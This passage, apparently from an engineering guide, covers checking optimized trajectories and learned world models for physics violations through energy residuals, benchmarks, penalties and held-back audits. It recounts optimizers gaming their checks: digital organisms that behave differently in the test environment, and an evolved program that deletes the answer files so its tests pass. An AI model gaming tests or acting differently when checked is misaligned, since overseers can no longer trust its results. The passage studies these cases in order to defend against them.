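Force and power limits are the easiest tests to run because they need only the existing log. Parameter variation needs new runs, in which the engineer keeps the winning controller and changes friction, mass or damping within the range the real machine might have. Suppose a 10 percent change in friction slows ordinary gaits by 5 percent and the winning gait by 80 percent. The winning gait then depends on a coefficient that nobody knows to within 10 percent, whether or not the simulator has the right value.

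The comparison with ordinary gaits matters because some systems amplify any change. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran identical models of a cart balancing a double pendulum in different releases of the same software. After one step the results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, but the difference grew tenfold every 32 steps and would be a hundred trillion times larger after about 450. A fixed list of motor commands could fail in such a system after any change, so the test is fairer for a controller that reacts to the current state.

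Parameter variation also assumes that the equations are right and only the numbers are uncertain. Changing the leg's mass or the friction coefficient will not make up for missing air resistance or a missing gyroscopic term. Running the controller in a second simulator helps only if the two make different mistakes. Acosta and colleagues found a mistake that two simulators shared, so comparing them with each other would have shown agreement. When the robot Cassie landed on the rear parts of its feet, it twisted more sharply in both Drake and MuJoCo than in reality. They suggest this is because both simulators apply contact forces at single points, which cannot resist twisting, while a real foot touches the ground over an area.

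Recordings of 22 real jumps made the error visible. For each jump, the simulated robot started in the state measured just before landing and received the motor torques measured on the real robot, and its motion was compared with the real robot's over the next 50 milliseconds. Using measured torques removed the controller and the delay between a command and the motor's response from the comparison. Errors in springs and joint damping had little time to build up in such a short window, so most of the difference came from the impact. Both simulators predicted the vertical speed of the robot's pelvis well.

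An engineer who suspects an optimized jump can use the same method on its most unusual moment, if the hardware can safely reproduce it. Good agreement on ordinary landings is weaker evidence about an unusual one. The engineer also can't determine the cause of a mismatch from the mismatch alone. Acosta and colleagues concluded that the Cassie models differed significantly from the real robot in ways the team could not identify, possibly including the spring constants and joint damping.

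Real hardware cannot break the laws of physics, but an optimizer can still exploit the conditions of the trial. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a circuit directly on a physical board. They wanted an oscillator with a steady frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and they had removed the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was using the board's tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to be steady enough during the 2-millisecond scoring period. A longer measurement, or the same test in a room without computers, would have exposed the exploit.

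## Checking trajectories imagined by learned world models

A planner can search for good actions in a learned world model, as it can in a hand-written simulator. Engineers train the model's neural network by reducing the difference between its predictions and recorded outcomes. This training doesn't force the predictions to conserve energy, momentum or mass.

The network may also have no masses, forces or contact log, so an engineer can't get the terms of a balance from it. The table shows what the engineer can do instead, depending on what the model predicts.

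| The model predicts | Check | The engineer supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | Compute the energy, momentum or mass and apply the balance | Masses, lengths and inertias | Contact forces are missing |
| Internal numbers with no stated meaning | Find a quantity that should stay constant and see whether it does | Recordings of a system that conserves something | The quantity may not be energy |
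| Video | Track objects and estimate their motion | The scale of the picture and the frame rate | Masses and forces are invisible |

### Predicted positions and velocities

If the network predicts joint angles and velocities, the engineer can use them with the real robot's masses to compute the energy from the usual formula. The motor torques are often available too, because the planner chose them.

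The engineer can work out the missing floor forces from the predicted motion. Suppose a model predicts that the upward speed of the 10 kg hopper's centre of mass increases from 1.0 to 1.3 m/s in 0.02 seconds, while its foot is 5 cm above the ground. Gravity should have slowed it by 0.2 m/s, so the motion needs an upward impulse of 10 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 5 N·s, but the hopper has nothing to push on. When the foot is on the ground, the same calculation gives the force the floor would have had to supply, which must satisfy the contact and friction rules.

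A small prediction error does not guarantee that the energy balance closes. A mass on a spring follows a circle on a scaled plot of position against velocity. If the circle has a radius of 1, a prediction 0.05 too far along it has the same squared error as a prediction 0.05 outside it. The first is slightly early but has the right energy, while the second has 10 percent too much energy.

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, measured both kinds of error on three systems without motors or friction: a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring. They trained a diffusion model, which predicts by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The model predicted how the state would change over 0.005 seconds, added the change to the state, and repeated this for 200 steps per run. The energy columns give the standard deviation of the energy within a run,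 in joules for a mass of 1 kg.

| System | Mean squared prediction error | Energy variation, true | Energy variation, predicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios are so large mainly because the true variation is almost zero. If the pendulum's starting angles and speeds covered their stated ranges evenly, it started with an average of about 5 J more energy than it would have hanging at rest. A variation of 0.023 J is about 0.5 percent of that, which a 1 percent limit would allow.

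But each run lasted only one second, about half a swing. If the energy climbed steadily, a standard deviation of 0.023 J would mean a gain of about 0.08 J in that time. At that rate, a ten-second plan would gain 0.8 J, or 16 percent. The standard deviation doesn't show whether the energy rose, fell or fluctuated, so an audit should also record the signed residual.

The diffusion model's energy varied even though Bukowski and colleagues corrected its predictions to conserve energy. They trained a second network to estimate the energy from the state, as the sum of a velocity-dependent part and a position-dependent part. After each predicted step, they moved the state to bring its estimated energy closer to the initial estimate. They attribute the remaining variation to the correction being soft and to errors accumulating from step to step.

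Error in the energy estimate may also have contributed. The estimate's R², the share of the variation in true energy that it explained, was at least 0.9999. An R² of exactly 0.9999 leaves an error of 1 percent of the spread in energy between runs. For the pendulum, with the same assumption about starting states, that is about 0.03 J, slightly more than the variation in the predicted runs. The correction could therefore have held the learned energy constant while the true energy varied by this much. Similarly, an engineer who uses a learned energy formula as a check can't reliably detect drift smaller than the formula's own error.

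### A quantity the model should preserve

DreamerV3, a widely studied world model, compresses each video frame into a long list of internal numbers and predicts how those numbers change. Like many world models, it does not predict positions or velocities, so an engineer checking its trajectories first has to find a combination of those numbers that should stay constant.

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) looked for a learned physical invariant in a DreamerV3 model trained on video of a frictionless pendulum swinging with its motor off. The training set had 204 clips of 120 small frames each. The model never received the pendulum's angle, speed or energy.

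The search used 52 other clips. Bao first reduced the internal state to the 12 combinations of numbers that varied most. The candidates were weighted sums of these 12 numbers and their products, with up to four factors in each product, which makes 1,819 terms. Each candidate received a score:

ratio = (average variance within a clip) / (variance over all clips)

A perfectly conserved quantity scores 0, and one that varies as much within a clip as across the whole set scores close to 1. Dividing by the overall variance rules out the useless answer of one constant for every clip.

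Finding the lowest ratio is a standard problem in linear algebra:

W·a = λ·T·a

Here a is the list of weights, W describes how the terms vary within clips, T describes how they vary overall, and λ is the ratio. Solving the equation once ranks all the candidates. The square of the energy is as constant as the energy, so the ranking alone can't determine which to use. Bao chose among combinations of the top eight candidates by how well they fitted the changes the model predicted over one step.

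In three separately trained models, the resulting quantity had a correlation of 0.967 to 0.975 with the pendulum's textbook energy. The quantity's variance within a clip was about 0.01 percent of its total variance.

These figures alone don't show that the models had learned to conserve energy, because Bao also found high correlations when running the same search on six untrained networks with random weights. One reached a correlation of 0.908, and four of the six exceeded 0.7, the threshold Bao had used in earlier experiments.

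An untrained network can do this because it received a real video frame at every step. The real pendulum kept its energy, and the network's internal numbers still carried information about the angle and speed. A search for something constant could then reconstruct the energy from them. A readable energy signal therefore does not prove that the model conserves energy when it predicts on its own. (The trained models were more consistent, since the correlations of the untrained ones ranged from 0.170 to 0.908.)

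A second control tested whether the search would find a conserved quantity where none existed. Bao trained three models on a damped pendulum that lost 17 percent of its energy per cycle. All its motions end at rest in the same position, so any continuous quantity that stayed constant along every motion would have the same value for all of them. The search found nothing comparable to its result for the frictionless pendulum. Its best candidates had ratios of 0.983 to 0.994 on clips held out from the fit, compared with 0.003 to 0.012 for the frictionless case.

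The search criterion also matters. Bukowski and colleagues trained networks to output a number that changed little from one step to the next but differed between runs. The number's R² with the true energy was 0.711 for the projectile, but below 0.001 for the pendulum and the spring. They conclude that requiring constancy alone is not enough to identify the energy.

The short time step may be part of the reason. A quantity that changes by 1 per second changes by only 0.005 per step, or 0.000025 when squared, so a test that compares neighbouring steps barely penalizes it. Bao's ratio covers the whole clip, so it would show the change.

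When Bukowski and colleagues added a small amount of information about the true energy at the start of each run, the R² rose to at least 0.996. Even with this help, a simpler model trained briefly on the pendulum reached only 0.781, because it had learned mostly the kinetic energy and missed the potential energy. An engineer using it as a check would see energy appear and vanish on every swing of a normal pendulum. Longer training on more data raised its R² to 0.9998.

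### What happens when the frames stop

A planner uses a world model without real frames, so the useful test is whether the conserved quantity stays constant when the model receives none. In Bao's models, it stayed nearly constant while they received real frames but drifted once they had to predict on their own.

Bao then corrected the drift during prediction. If C is the quantity, C₀ its starting value and z the reduced internal state, each step applied

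z_new = z − α·(C(z) − C₀)·∇C / |∇C|²

The gradient ∇C points in the direction in which C increases fastest. The number α sets how much of the drift to remove at each step, up to 0.4 in these tests. With α at 0.4, the error in the predicted video over 50 steps fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three models.

For comparison, Bao forced the models to hold randomly chosen quantities constant. Across 60 such trials, the median change was a 54 percent increase in error. On two of the models, none of the 20 random quantities did better than the recovered one. On the third model, three random quantities did better, and the best cut the error by 21.9 percent, against 2.9 percent for the recovered quantity. Bao does not know why this model differed.

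The effect is small, and Bao measured it on the same 52 clips used to find the quantity. The result suggests that the drift causes some of the prediction error, but most of the error remained after the correction.

This quantity could also match the textbook energy only approximately, because the simulator behind the videos uses semi-implicit Euler, which makes the textbook energy of its pendulum oscillate by about 12 percent without any long-term drift. An engineer who applied the textbook formula to the model's predictions could not treat a 5 percent variation as a fault, because the training videos contain larger ones.

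Using this method on a robot would be harder. A motor adds energy, so the quantity should change whenever the motor does work, and the engineer would need to know by how much. The engineer could instead start from several states along the optimized trajectory, set the actions to zero and check whether the quantity stays constant. This check works only if the real system would conserve the quantity with the actions at zero, and it cannot reveal errors that the motor commands trigger. Bao did not test nonzero actions, contacts or several interacting objects.

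### Motion estimated from video

Some models output only video. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of such models on robot tasks, including picking up fruit, pouring and folding. Each model received a starting image and either motor commands or a written instruction, and generated the rest of the clip.

Part of the benchmark calculates motion directly. A tracking program, SAM2.1, follows an object's outline and gives its centre in every frame. The height of a falling object should follow a parabola,

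y(t) = ½gt² + v₀t + y₀

with y measured downward. The scoring program fits a parabola and multiplies three factors. They cover the direction of the acceleration, its size, and whether it is the same in the first and second halves of the fall.

The size test compares the fitted acceleration with 2Δy/Δt², where Δy is the distance the object fell in the clip and Δt is the time it took, and does not use the real value of g. An object dropped from 0.5 m should land after 0.32 seconds on Earth and 0.79 seconds on the Moon. Both falls would pass, because in each the acceleration is constant and agrees with the distance and time.

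To test the strength of gravity, the engineer needs to know how much distance a pixel covers. If a 10 cm object spans 50 pixels, each pixel covers 2 mm at that distance from the camera. Suppose the tracker makes independent errors of about one pixel and the video has 30 frames per second. An acceleration estimated from three consecutive frames would have an error of about 4.4 m/s², nearly half of g. Fitting a parabola to ten frames reduces the error to about 0.16 m/s², which is accurate enough to detect lunar gravity or a 5 percent error in g. The fit is valid only if the object doesn't bounce during those frames.

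The program also compares the heights of successive bounces, which is the closest it comes to an energy balance. If the second bounce is 20 percent higher than the first, the object has gained at least 20 percent in energy with no visible source. In an otherwise perfect clip, this would lower the score by only about 8 points out of 100. A score like this is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether one trajectory is possible.

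The 12 models averaged between 7 and 25.5 points out of 100 on this part of the benchmark. A clip with no clear motion can score at most 5, so a low average may mean that objects moved wrongly or hardly moved at all. In a test of the scoring with artificial trajectories, a random path scored 24 points, although Yang and colleagues had intended it to score about 5.

They used a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, to check for faults that are hard to calculate, such as an object changing shape or turning into a different one. The model compared pairs of frames from each clip, and its judgements of whether an object stayed consistent matched human judgements 87 percent of the time. For objects that were partly or fully hidden for a while, the agreement was 85 percent.

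*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) relied on human judgement for a wider range of laws. They generated 2,000 videos with eight models from 250 prompts and recruited 459 people to rate them. Each person rated about 13 videos on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings covered 13 laws, two to four of which applied to each video. They kept 352 raters after removing those who gave everything the same score, skipped the videos or showed other signs of inattention.

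Energy is not among the 13 laws, because viewers can't see it. The momentum question covers only whether objects move in plausible directions after a collision. The closest question to a mass balance is whether liquid appears from nowhere or disappears.

The ratings are reliable for ranking models but less so for judging a single video. When Lin and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two halves, the overall rankings from each half had an average correlation of 0.93. But two people comparing the same pair of videos preferred the same one only 73 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

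Human ratings can also conflict with a conservation law. One prompt asked for a steel ball that rolls into another, "both ceasing motion". Raters gave the resulting video 4.7 for the collision and 4.3 for momentum. If the second ball was at rest and both stopped on contact, the first ball lost its momentum faster than friction on a flat surface could have removed it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the video 1 for both laws, and its response cited conservation of momentum. Lin and colleagues present this as an example of Gemini being too strict, but a momentum balance might well support the low scores.

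They also trained an open model, PhyJudge-9B, to imitate the human ratings. They tested it on videos from Veo 3.1, a generator left out of the training data. Its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for Gemini. This figure measures bias in the averages and can hide large errors on individual videos. If people gave two videos a 3 and the judge gave them a 1 and a 5, the bias would be zero. In one clip of a kicked ball, people rated the collision 1 and PhyJudge-9B rated it 3.

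### Predicting success after an action that should fail

Some predictions are physically plausible but don't follow from the action. Suppose a robot arm is carrying an apple to a crate, and the planner commands the hand to open when it is halfway there. The predicted video may show the apple moving smoothly, keeping its shape and landing normally in the crate, but this is wrong because the apple should have fallen when the hand opened.

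Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias. They suggest it comes from the training data, since robot recordings mostly show successful attempts. A model can then learn that an apple near a robot hand usually ends up in the crate, whatever the hand does.

The test takes the commands from a successful attempt and changes them in one of six ways, such as halving the commands that close the hand, releasing the object too early, or making the arm overshoot. The world model generates a video for each set of commands. A vision-language model then compares seven frames from near the end and decides by majority vote whether the object is in the same place in both videos. If it is, the test counts the prediction as biased.

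| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Outcome changed after a failing action |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, further trained on one robot | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, further trained on one robot | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

Further training on a particular robot made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at ordinary tasks but worse at showing failures. A planner would be especially vulnerable to missed failures. If its score penalizes effort, a weak grip that succeeds only in the model scores higher than a firm one.

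The test compares only how the two videos end, so it does not measure false success directly. The larger DreamDojo completed 18 percent of ordinary tasks before the further training, so many of its matching pairs may show two failures, which the test would count as bias. For Wan 2.1, the test may undercount bias. In a smaller study, people found only 6.9 percent of its clips physically plausible, and a clip that becomes incoherent is unlikely to match another.

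The automatic judge agreed with people in 87.8 percent of cases, excluding borderline ones. It was much less reliable for Happy Horse, a commercial video model, where it found only a third of the cases people had marked as biased. The paper gives two different bias rates for this model in the smaller study, 62.1 percent in the text and 35.7 percent in a table.

A physical check can catch some of these predictions if it uses the commanded action. One written instruction is to pick up an apple with a grip force of 0.1 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a finger on each side, friction can support at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 N. A 200-gram apple weighs nearly 2 N, so lifting it would take about twenty times the available friction, even though the video could look perfect.

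### Checks on plans that exploited a learned model

If a learned model of the ball-and-cup task from the first section predicts that the ball continues through the bottom of the cup, the ball's energy and momentum can both balance, as they do for the ramp in the wall. To catch this error, the engineer would need to check the gap between the ball and the cup along the ball's whole path, using their real shapes.

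In the chemical reactor, where abrupt valve movements drove the real pressure over its limit, a mass balance might have exposed the bad prediction. Suppose, in an invented vessel of 10 m³ at 400 K, the valves let in 10 moles of gas per second more than they let out, for one minute. The extra 600 moles would raise the pressure by

600 × 8.314 × 400 / 10 ≈ 200,000 Pa

or 200 kPa, if no reaction used up the gas. A model that predicted steady pressure would have lost the gas somewhere. The engineer would have to know the flow through each valve and allow for the reactions. A simple limit on how fast the valves may move would be easier to apply, and it would have flagged the plan before anyone looked at the predicted pressure.

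None of the four 2026 studies measured physical violations on trajectories chosen by an optimizer. Bukowski and colleagues started their runs from sampled states, and Bao set every action to zero. Yang and colleagues used recorded commands with fixed changes, while Lin and colleagues used written prompts. Their results show how often models break physical laws in ordinary use. A planner that searches for high scores could find much larger violations.

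A pendulum with a motor would be enough to measure how the energy residual differs between random and optimized plans. An engineer could train a world model on it, run 1,000 random plans and one optimized plan of the same length inside the model, and compute each plan's residual, which is the energy gained minus the motor's work. The random plans would show the model's ordinary residual. If the optimized plan had a far larger one, replaying its actions in an accurate simulator would show how much of its score depended on the extra energy.

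## Using the check inside the optimizer

An engineer can use the residual in four ways. The simplest is to let the optimizer finish and report the winning trajectory's residual next to its score. The engineer can also make the optimizer reject every trajectory whose residual exceeds a limit, or subtract from each score a penalty that grows with the residual. The fourth way is to treat a large residual as a reason to repair the simulator and search again.

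| Use | What speaks for it | Evidence of faults it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Report after optimization | The search has no incentive to hide the fault | None, though the search may waste its whole run on an exploit |
| Reject above a limit | No score is high enough to buy off a violation | The rejected runs, unless the program saves them |
| Subtract a penalty | The search learns which way leads out of the fault | The fault's true size, because the search shrinks or spreads the surplus |
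| Repair and search again | The fault is gone from all later runs | The ability to reproduce the exploit, unless the engineer keeps the old version |

Reporting the residual only after the search ends can waste computation. If a search of 100,000 jumps finds a way to exploit a simulator error after 2,000, it may spend the other 98,000 refining a motion that no machine can perform. Checking the best jump so far after every 1,000 candidates limits the waste, still without using the residual to choose between candidates.

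If the optimizer rejects trajectories that fail the check, the program should save and count them. A rejection rate that climbs from 1 percent to 40 percent during a search is a strong sign that the search is moving toward trajectories that exploit a fault in the simulator, even if the final trajectory passes the check.

### A tolerance is a budget

Suppose the optimizer rejects any run in which a single step creates more than 0.1 J. That seems strict, since 0.1 J lifts the 10 kg hopper by only 1 mm. But at 250 steps per second, a 10-second run has 2,500 steps. An exploit that creates just under 0.1 J at every step passes every test and collects

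0.1 J × 250 per second × 10 s = 250 J

which is enough to lift the hopper about 2.5 m.

A cumulative limit closes this gap because ordinary errors mostly cancel while the exploit's gains add up. With the random error of 0.01 J per step assumed earlier, the total error over 2,500 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 J. A limit of 2 J is four standard deviations, so almost every run without an exploit passes, and the free height is at most 2 cm.

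As with the passivity observer, an early loss can hide a later gain. After a hard landing that destroys an unrecorded 30 J, a jump can create 32 J and still pass. To prevent this, the program keeps a running sum S of the residuals r and never lets it fall below zero:

S_new = max(0, S + r)

The run fails as soon as S exceeds 2 J. Earlier losses no longer offset later gains, so no stretch of a passing run can create more than 2 J. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about one ordinary run in 8,000 fails.

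The limit should not grow in proportion to the length of the run, because that would turn it back into an allowance per second. In a one-minute run of 15,000 steps, the random error has a standard deviation of 1.2 J. Four standard deviations come to 4.9 J, but a proportional limit would allow 12 J.

### Setting the price of a violation

A rejection rule treats residuals of 3 J and 300 J the same when both exceed the limit. Early in training, almost every run may exceed it, which leaves the optimizer with nothing to learn from. A penalty that grows with the residual lets the optimizer favor runs with smaller violations. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, for example, penalizes energy violations during training.

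The penalty has to be larger than the score gained from the violation. If the hopper's score is its height in centimetres, each joule of surplus energy adds about 1 point. At a penalty of 0.5 points per joule, creating 100 J adds 102 points and subtracts 50, so the exploit still raises the score. At 2 points per joule, it lowers the score. But if the score also includes a 100-point bonus for clearing a bar 5 cm above the highest jump possible without surplus energy, creating the missing 4.9 J subtracts only 9.8 points and secures the bonus.

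If the residual is squared at each step, as is common in machine learning, the optimizer can also greatly reduce the penalty by spreading an energy surplus over many steps, until each step looks almost like ordinary error. A surplus of 50 J in one step gives a penalty of 2,500. Spread evenly over 2,500 steps, the same surplus is 0.02 J per step, and the squares add up to only 1. Penalizing the running sum S avoids this.

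*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* points out that a reward made only of conservation residuals is zero throughout any real environment, because real physics obeys the conservation laws. The paper treats this as a drawback for guiding learning, but it is an advantage in a penalty against exploits, because policies that don't exploit the simulator would keep their ranking. Simulators drift, however, so the penalty should start above the residual level of reference runs at similar speeds, or it will also discourage fast but legitimate motion.

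### An experiment with penalized models

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested a related penalty on neural networks that predict the motion of the Acrobot pendulum. They trained 84 networks, 12 for each of seven penalty weights from 0 to 100. The 12 differed in network size, amount of training data and random seed. The training loss was

prediction error + λ · Σ wᵢ·pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the amount by which a predicted step violates invariant i, wᵢ puts the invariants on a common scale and λ is the penalty weight. For energy, pᵢ is the change in energy over the step.

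Each network then predicted many steps on its own, and was measured by the number of steps before its error passed a fixed threshold. Without the penalty, this number was about 46. The table compares the penalized networks with matching unpenalized ones.

| Penalty weight λ | One-step error | Residual over a long prediction | Change in steps before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | −0.1 |
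| 0.01 | × 1.01 | × 1.00 | −1.3 |
| 0.1 | × 1.04 | × 0.99 | −2.1 |
| 1 | × 1.57 | × 0.83 | −4.0 |
| 10 | × 7.5 | × 0.87 | −20.0 |
| 100 | × 64 | × 0.79 | −36.8 |

At the largest weight, the residual was still 0.79 of its original value, while the one-step error had grown 64-fold and the networks had lost most of their useful range. No weight improved long-horizon accuracy. The small drops in accuracy at the three lowest weights are probably noise, because some of them became small gains when the paper used a different error threshold. The large drops at weights of 10 and 100 appeared at every threshold.

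According to the paper, the residual persisted because the penalty acted on single steps, while the residual was measured over a hundred consecutive steps. The per-step energy limit has much the same weakness.

The residual was more useful as a diagnostic than as a penalty. Among the 12 networks trained without a penalty, its rank correlation with long-horizon accuracy was 0.77. One-step error had a stronger correlation, at 0.93, but computing it requires recordings of the true motion, whereas the residual needs only the network's predictions.

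The experiment involved training models rather than policies, so it is only an analogy for penalties in an optimizer. Unlike a network, which can change only its predictions of a fixed system, a policy can change what the robot does, so a penalty might steer it away from the faulty region altogether.

### Keeping some checks out of the objective

When an optimizer uses a check to choose a trajectory, passing that check is weak evidence that the trajectory is sound. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which such a check failed. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

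Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then randomized the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

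For a robot, this means computing the residual on the scored run, not in a separate test, and keeping some checks out of the optimizer. If the optimizer uses a cumulative energy limit, the engineer could hold back the angular momentum balance, the path check for collisions and the inverse dynamics comparison of joint torques. A second energy limit over a different window would be a poor choice to hold back, because it nearly duplicates the one the optimizer already uses.

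A reserved check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If an engineer adjusts the score after each failure and searches again until the reserved check passes, the engineer is manually selecting trajectories that pass it. After several rounds, the final audit needs a check that played no part in those decisions.

A check inside a search must also treat missing results as failures. Lehman and colleagues report that in one program-repair experiment, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers. The test code gave a perfect score when it found no files, so the program and all its competitors scored perfectly. Physics code can fail in a similar way. In many programming languages, a calculation that breaks down returns NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison of NaN with a limit is false. The check should therefore accept a run only if the residual is at most 2 J,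 because the rule "reject if the residual exceeds 2 J" would let a broken run pass.

### Repairing the simulator and searching again

After Sims patched the integrator and the collision code, his swimmers and jumpers eventually evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical law.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, making the time steps so large that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force, and this spurious energy let the robots move across the ground by vibrating. The team increased damping at ground contact, raised the minimum number of cells and changed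 the rule for choosing the time step.

A patch like this changes what counts as a normal residual, so the engineer has to measure the reference trajectories again. Replaying the saved exploit's actions in every new version is a good regression test, although a normal replay doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

William Punch's team worked with physicists to search for low-energy carbon structures. The search algorithm put all the atoms at one point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case. After a patch, the algorithm violated a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

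Lehman and colleagues don't explain why patching worked for Sims but not for Punch. One possible reason is that Punch's search used the faulty formula itself as the score, so any arrangement of atoms could win if the formula gave it too low an energy. There are far more impossible arrangements than anyone would think to test. Sims scored speed, and his integration error mainly helped creatures that twitched quickly. Once the error was fixed, creatures that swam normally could compete.

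These stories can't show how often repair succeeds. The editors chose their collection from 90 submissions, and they were looking for surprises.

### Why some exploitable error remains

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains why patching may never end. It concerns pairs of policies where one does better in the simulator and the other does better in reality.

The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the simulated score and the real score each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small step raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, and the policies at the two ends of that step form a reversed pair. A simulator has no reversed pairs only if the directions agree everywhere. Both scores are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities,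 so if the directions agree exactly throughout one small region, they agree exactly everywhere.

Besides the assumptions in the first section, the proof requires that the reward is the same in both worlds and that the set of policies includes at least one policy together with all small variations of it. The result holds even for nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem usually still applies when the optimizer rejects violations. Suppose the optimizer accepts only policies with an expected residual below 2 J. If one policy has an expected residual of 1 J, policies with slightly different action probabilities are also below the limit. The accepted set therefore contains a small region of policies, and the theorem applies there unless the simulator ranks them all correctly, or either the simulator or the real world gives them all the same score. A residual check can remove particular exploits,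 but it does not make an imperfect simulator safe to optimize in.

The theorem doesn't apply to a short fixed list of candidates, such as ten gaits, and an imperfect simulator may rank all ten correctly. The paper found no general condition that separates safe lists from unsafe ones.

The rough bound on the size of a reversal in the first section has an exact version. With rewards again between 0 and 1, the two worlds can't disagree about a pair by more than this share of the maximum score in both directions:

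(H − 1)·δ / (1 + (H − 1)·δ)

H is the effective number of steps the score counts, and δ is again the largest error in the next-state probabilities. The paper gives an example that reaches this limit exactly, so no tighter formula could hold in general. The table uses δ = 0.001 and the hopper's 250 steps per second.

| Effective horizon | Time | Largest reversal, % of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
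| 10 steps | 0.04 s | 0.9% |
| 115 steps | 0.46 s (one jump) | 10% |
| 2,500 steps | 10 s | 71% |

Even this formula is of little help with an ordinary physics engine. Because δ compares probabilities and not distances, two deterministic simulators whose foot positions differ by a micrometre have a δ of 1, its maximum. The formula then allows a reversal of 90 percent over only ten steps. The formula becomes useful when the model is noisy or the engineer groups nearby states together.

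### Training a simulator against an adversary

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, measure errors by distance, so a micrometre counts as a micrometre. They also train the simulator specifically for the policies that would exploit it. Their goal is to find the simulator M̂ that minimizes

the largest value of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)| over all policies π

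where M is the real system and V is a policy's expected score. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Reversed pairs may remain, but the differences in score behind them become smaller.

The method repeats three steps. First, a neural network called a critic learns to tell real next states from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error in each situation. Next, an adversarial policy acts in the real system and receives a reward equal to the estimated error, which steers it toward situations where the simulator is most wrong. Finally, the simulator trains on the data collected there.

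The theory behind the cycle bounds the largest gap in score by

γ · L · (largest total error that any policy can collect)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later steps and L is the most that the expected score can change per unit of distance between states. If γ is 0.99, L is 5 points per metre and no policy can collect more than 0.02 m of discounted error, the simulated and real scores differ by at most 0.1 points. The bound works in one direction only. A policy may collect large errors that barely affect its score.

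Guarantees based on average error over the training data also hold only if that data covers the states that exploiting policies visit. If such a policy spends 10 percent of its time in situations that make up 0.01 percent of the data, the bound becomes at least 1,000 times looser. If the data never includes those situations, there is no guarantee, so the adversary is used to collect the missing data.

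Dann and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, starting from data that contained few difficult events such as ground contacts and joint-limit rebounds. The method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. On the pendulum, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The standard model trained only on the initial data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using an adversary and how much from collecting any new data in those regions.

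In a second experiment, both methods had one million steps of interaction. The comparison method collected its data with a policy that sought high task rewards. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator and tested them in the original environment. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target. Policies trained in the adversarially trained simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained in the comparison method's simulators failed on three.

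The "real" environment in these tests was a simulator, so the results do not show transfer to hardware. An adversary of this kind finds only differences between the learned simulator and the system it copies, so it will miss any error that the copy reproduces accurately, such as creating energy during some motion.

An engineer with a hand-written simulator can adapt the idea without real data by running a separate search that uses the energy residual as its score. Because this search targets motions that create energy, it may find a fault before the main optimizer does. The engineer can then fix the fault and keep the motion as a test. But the search won't detect missing drag, an overpowered motor or any other exploit that leaves the energy balance intact.
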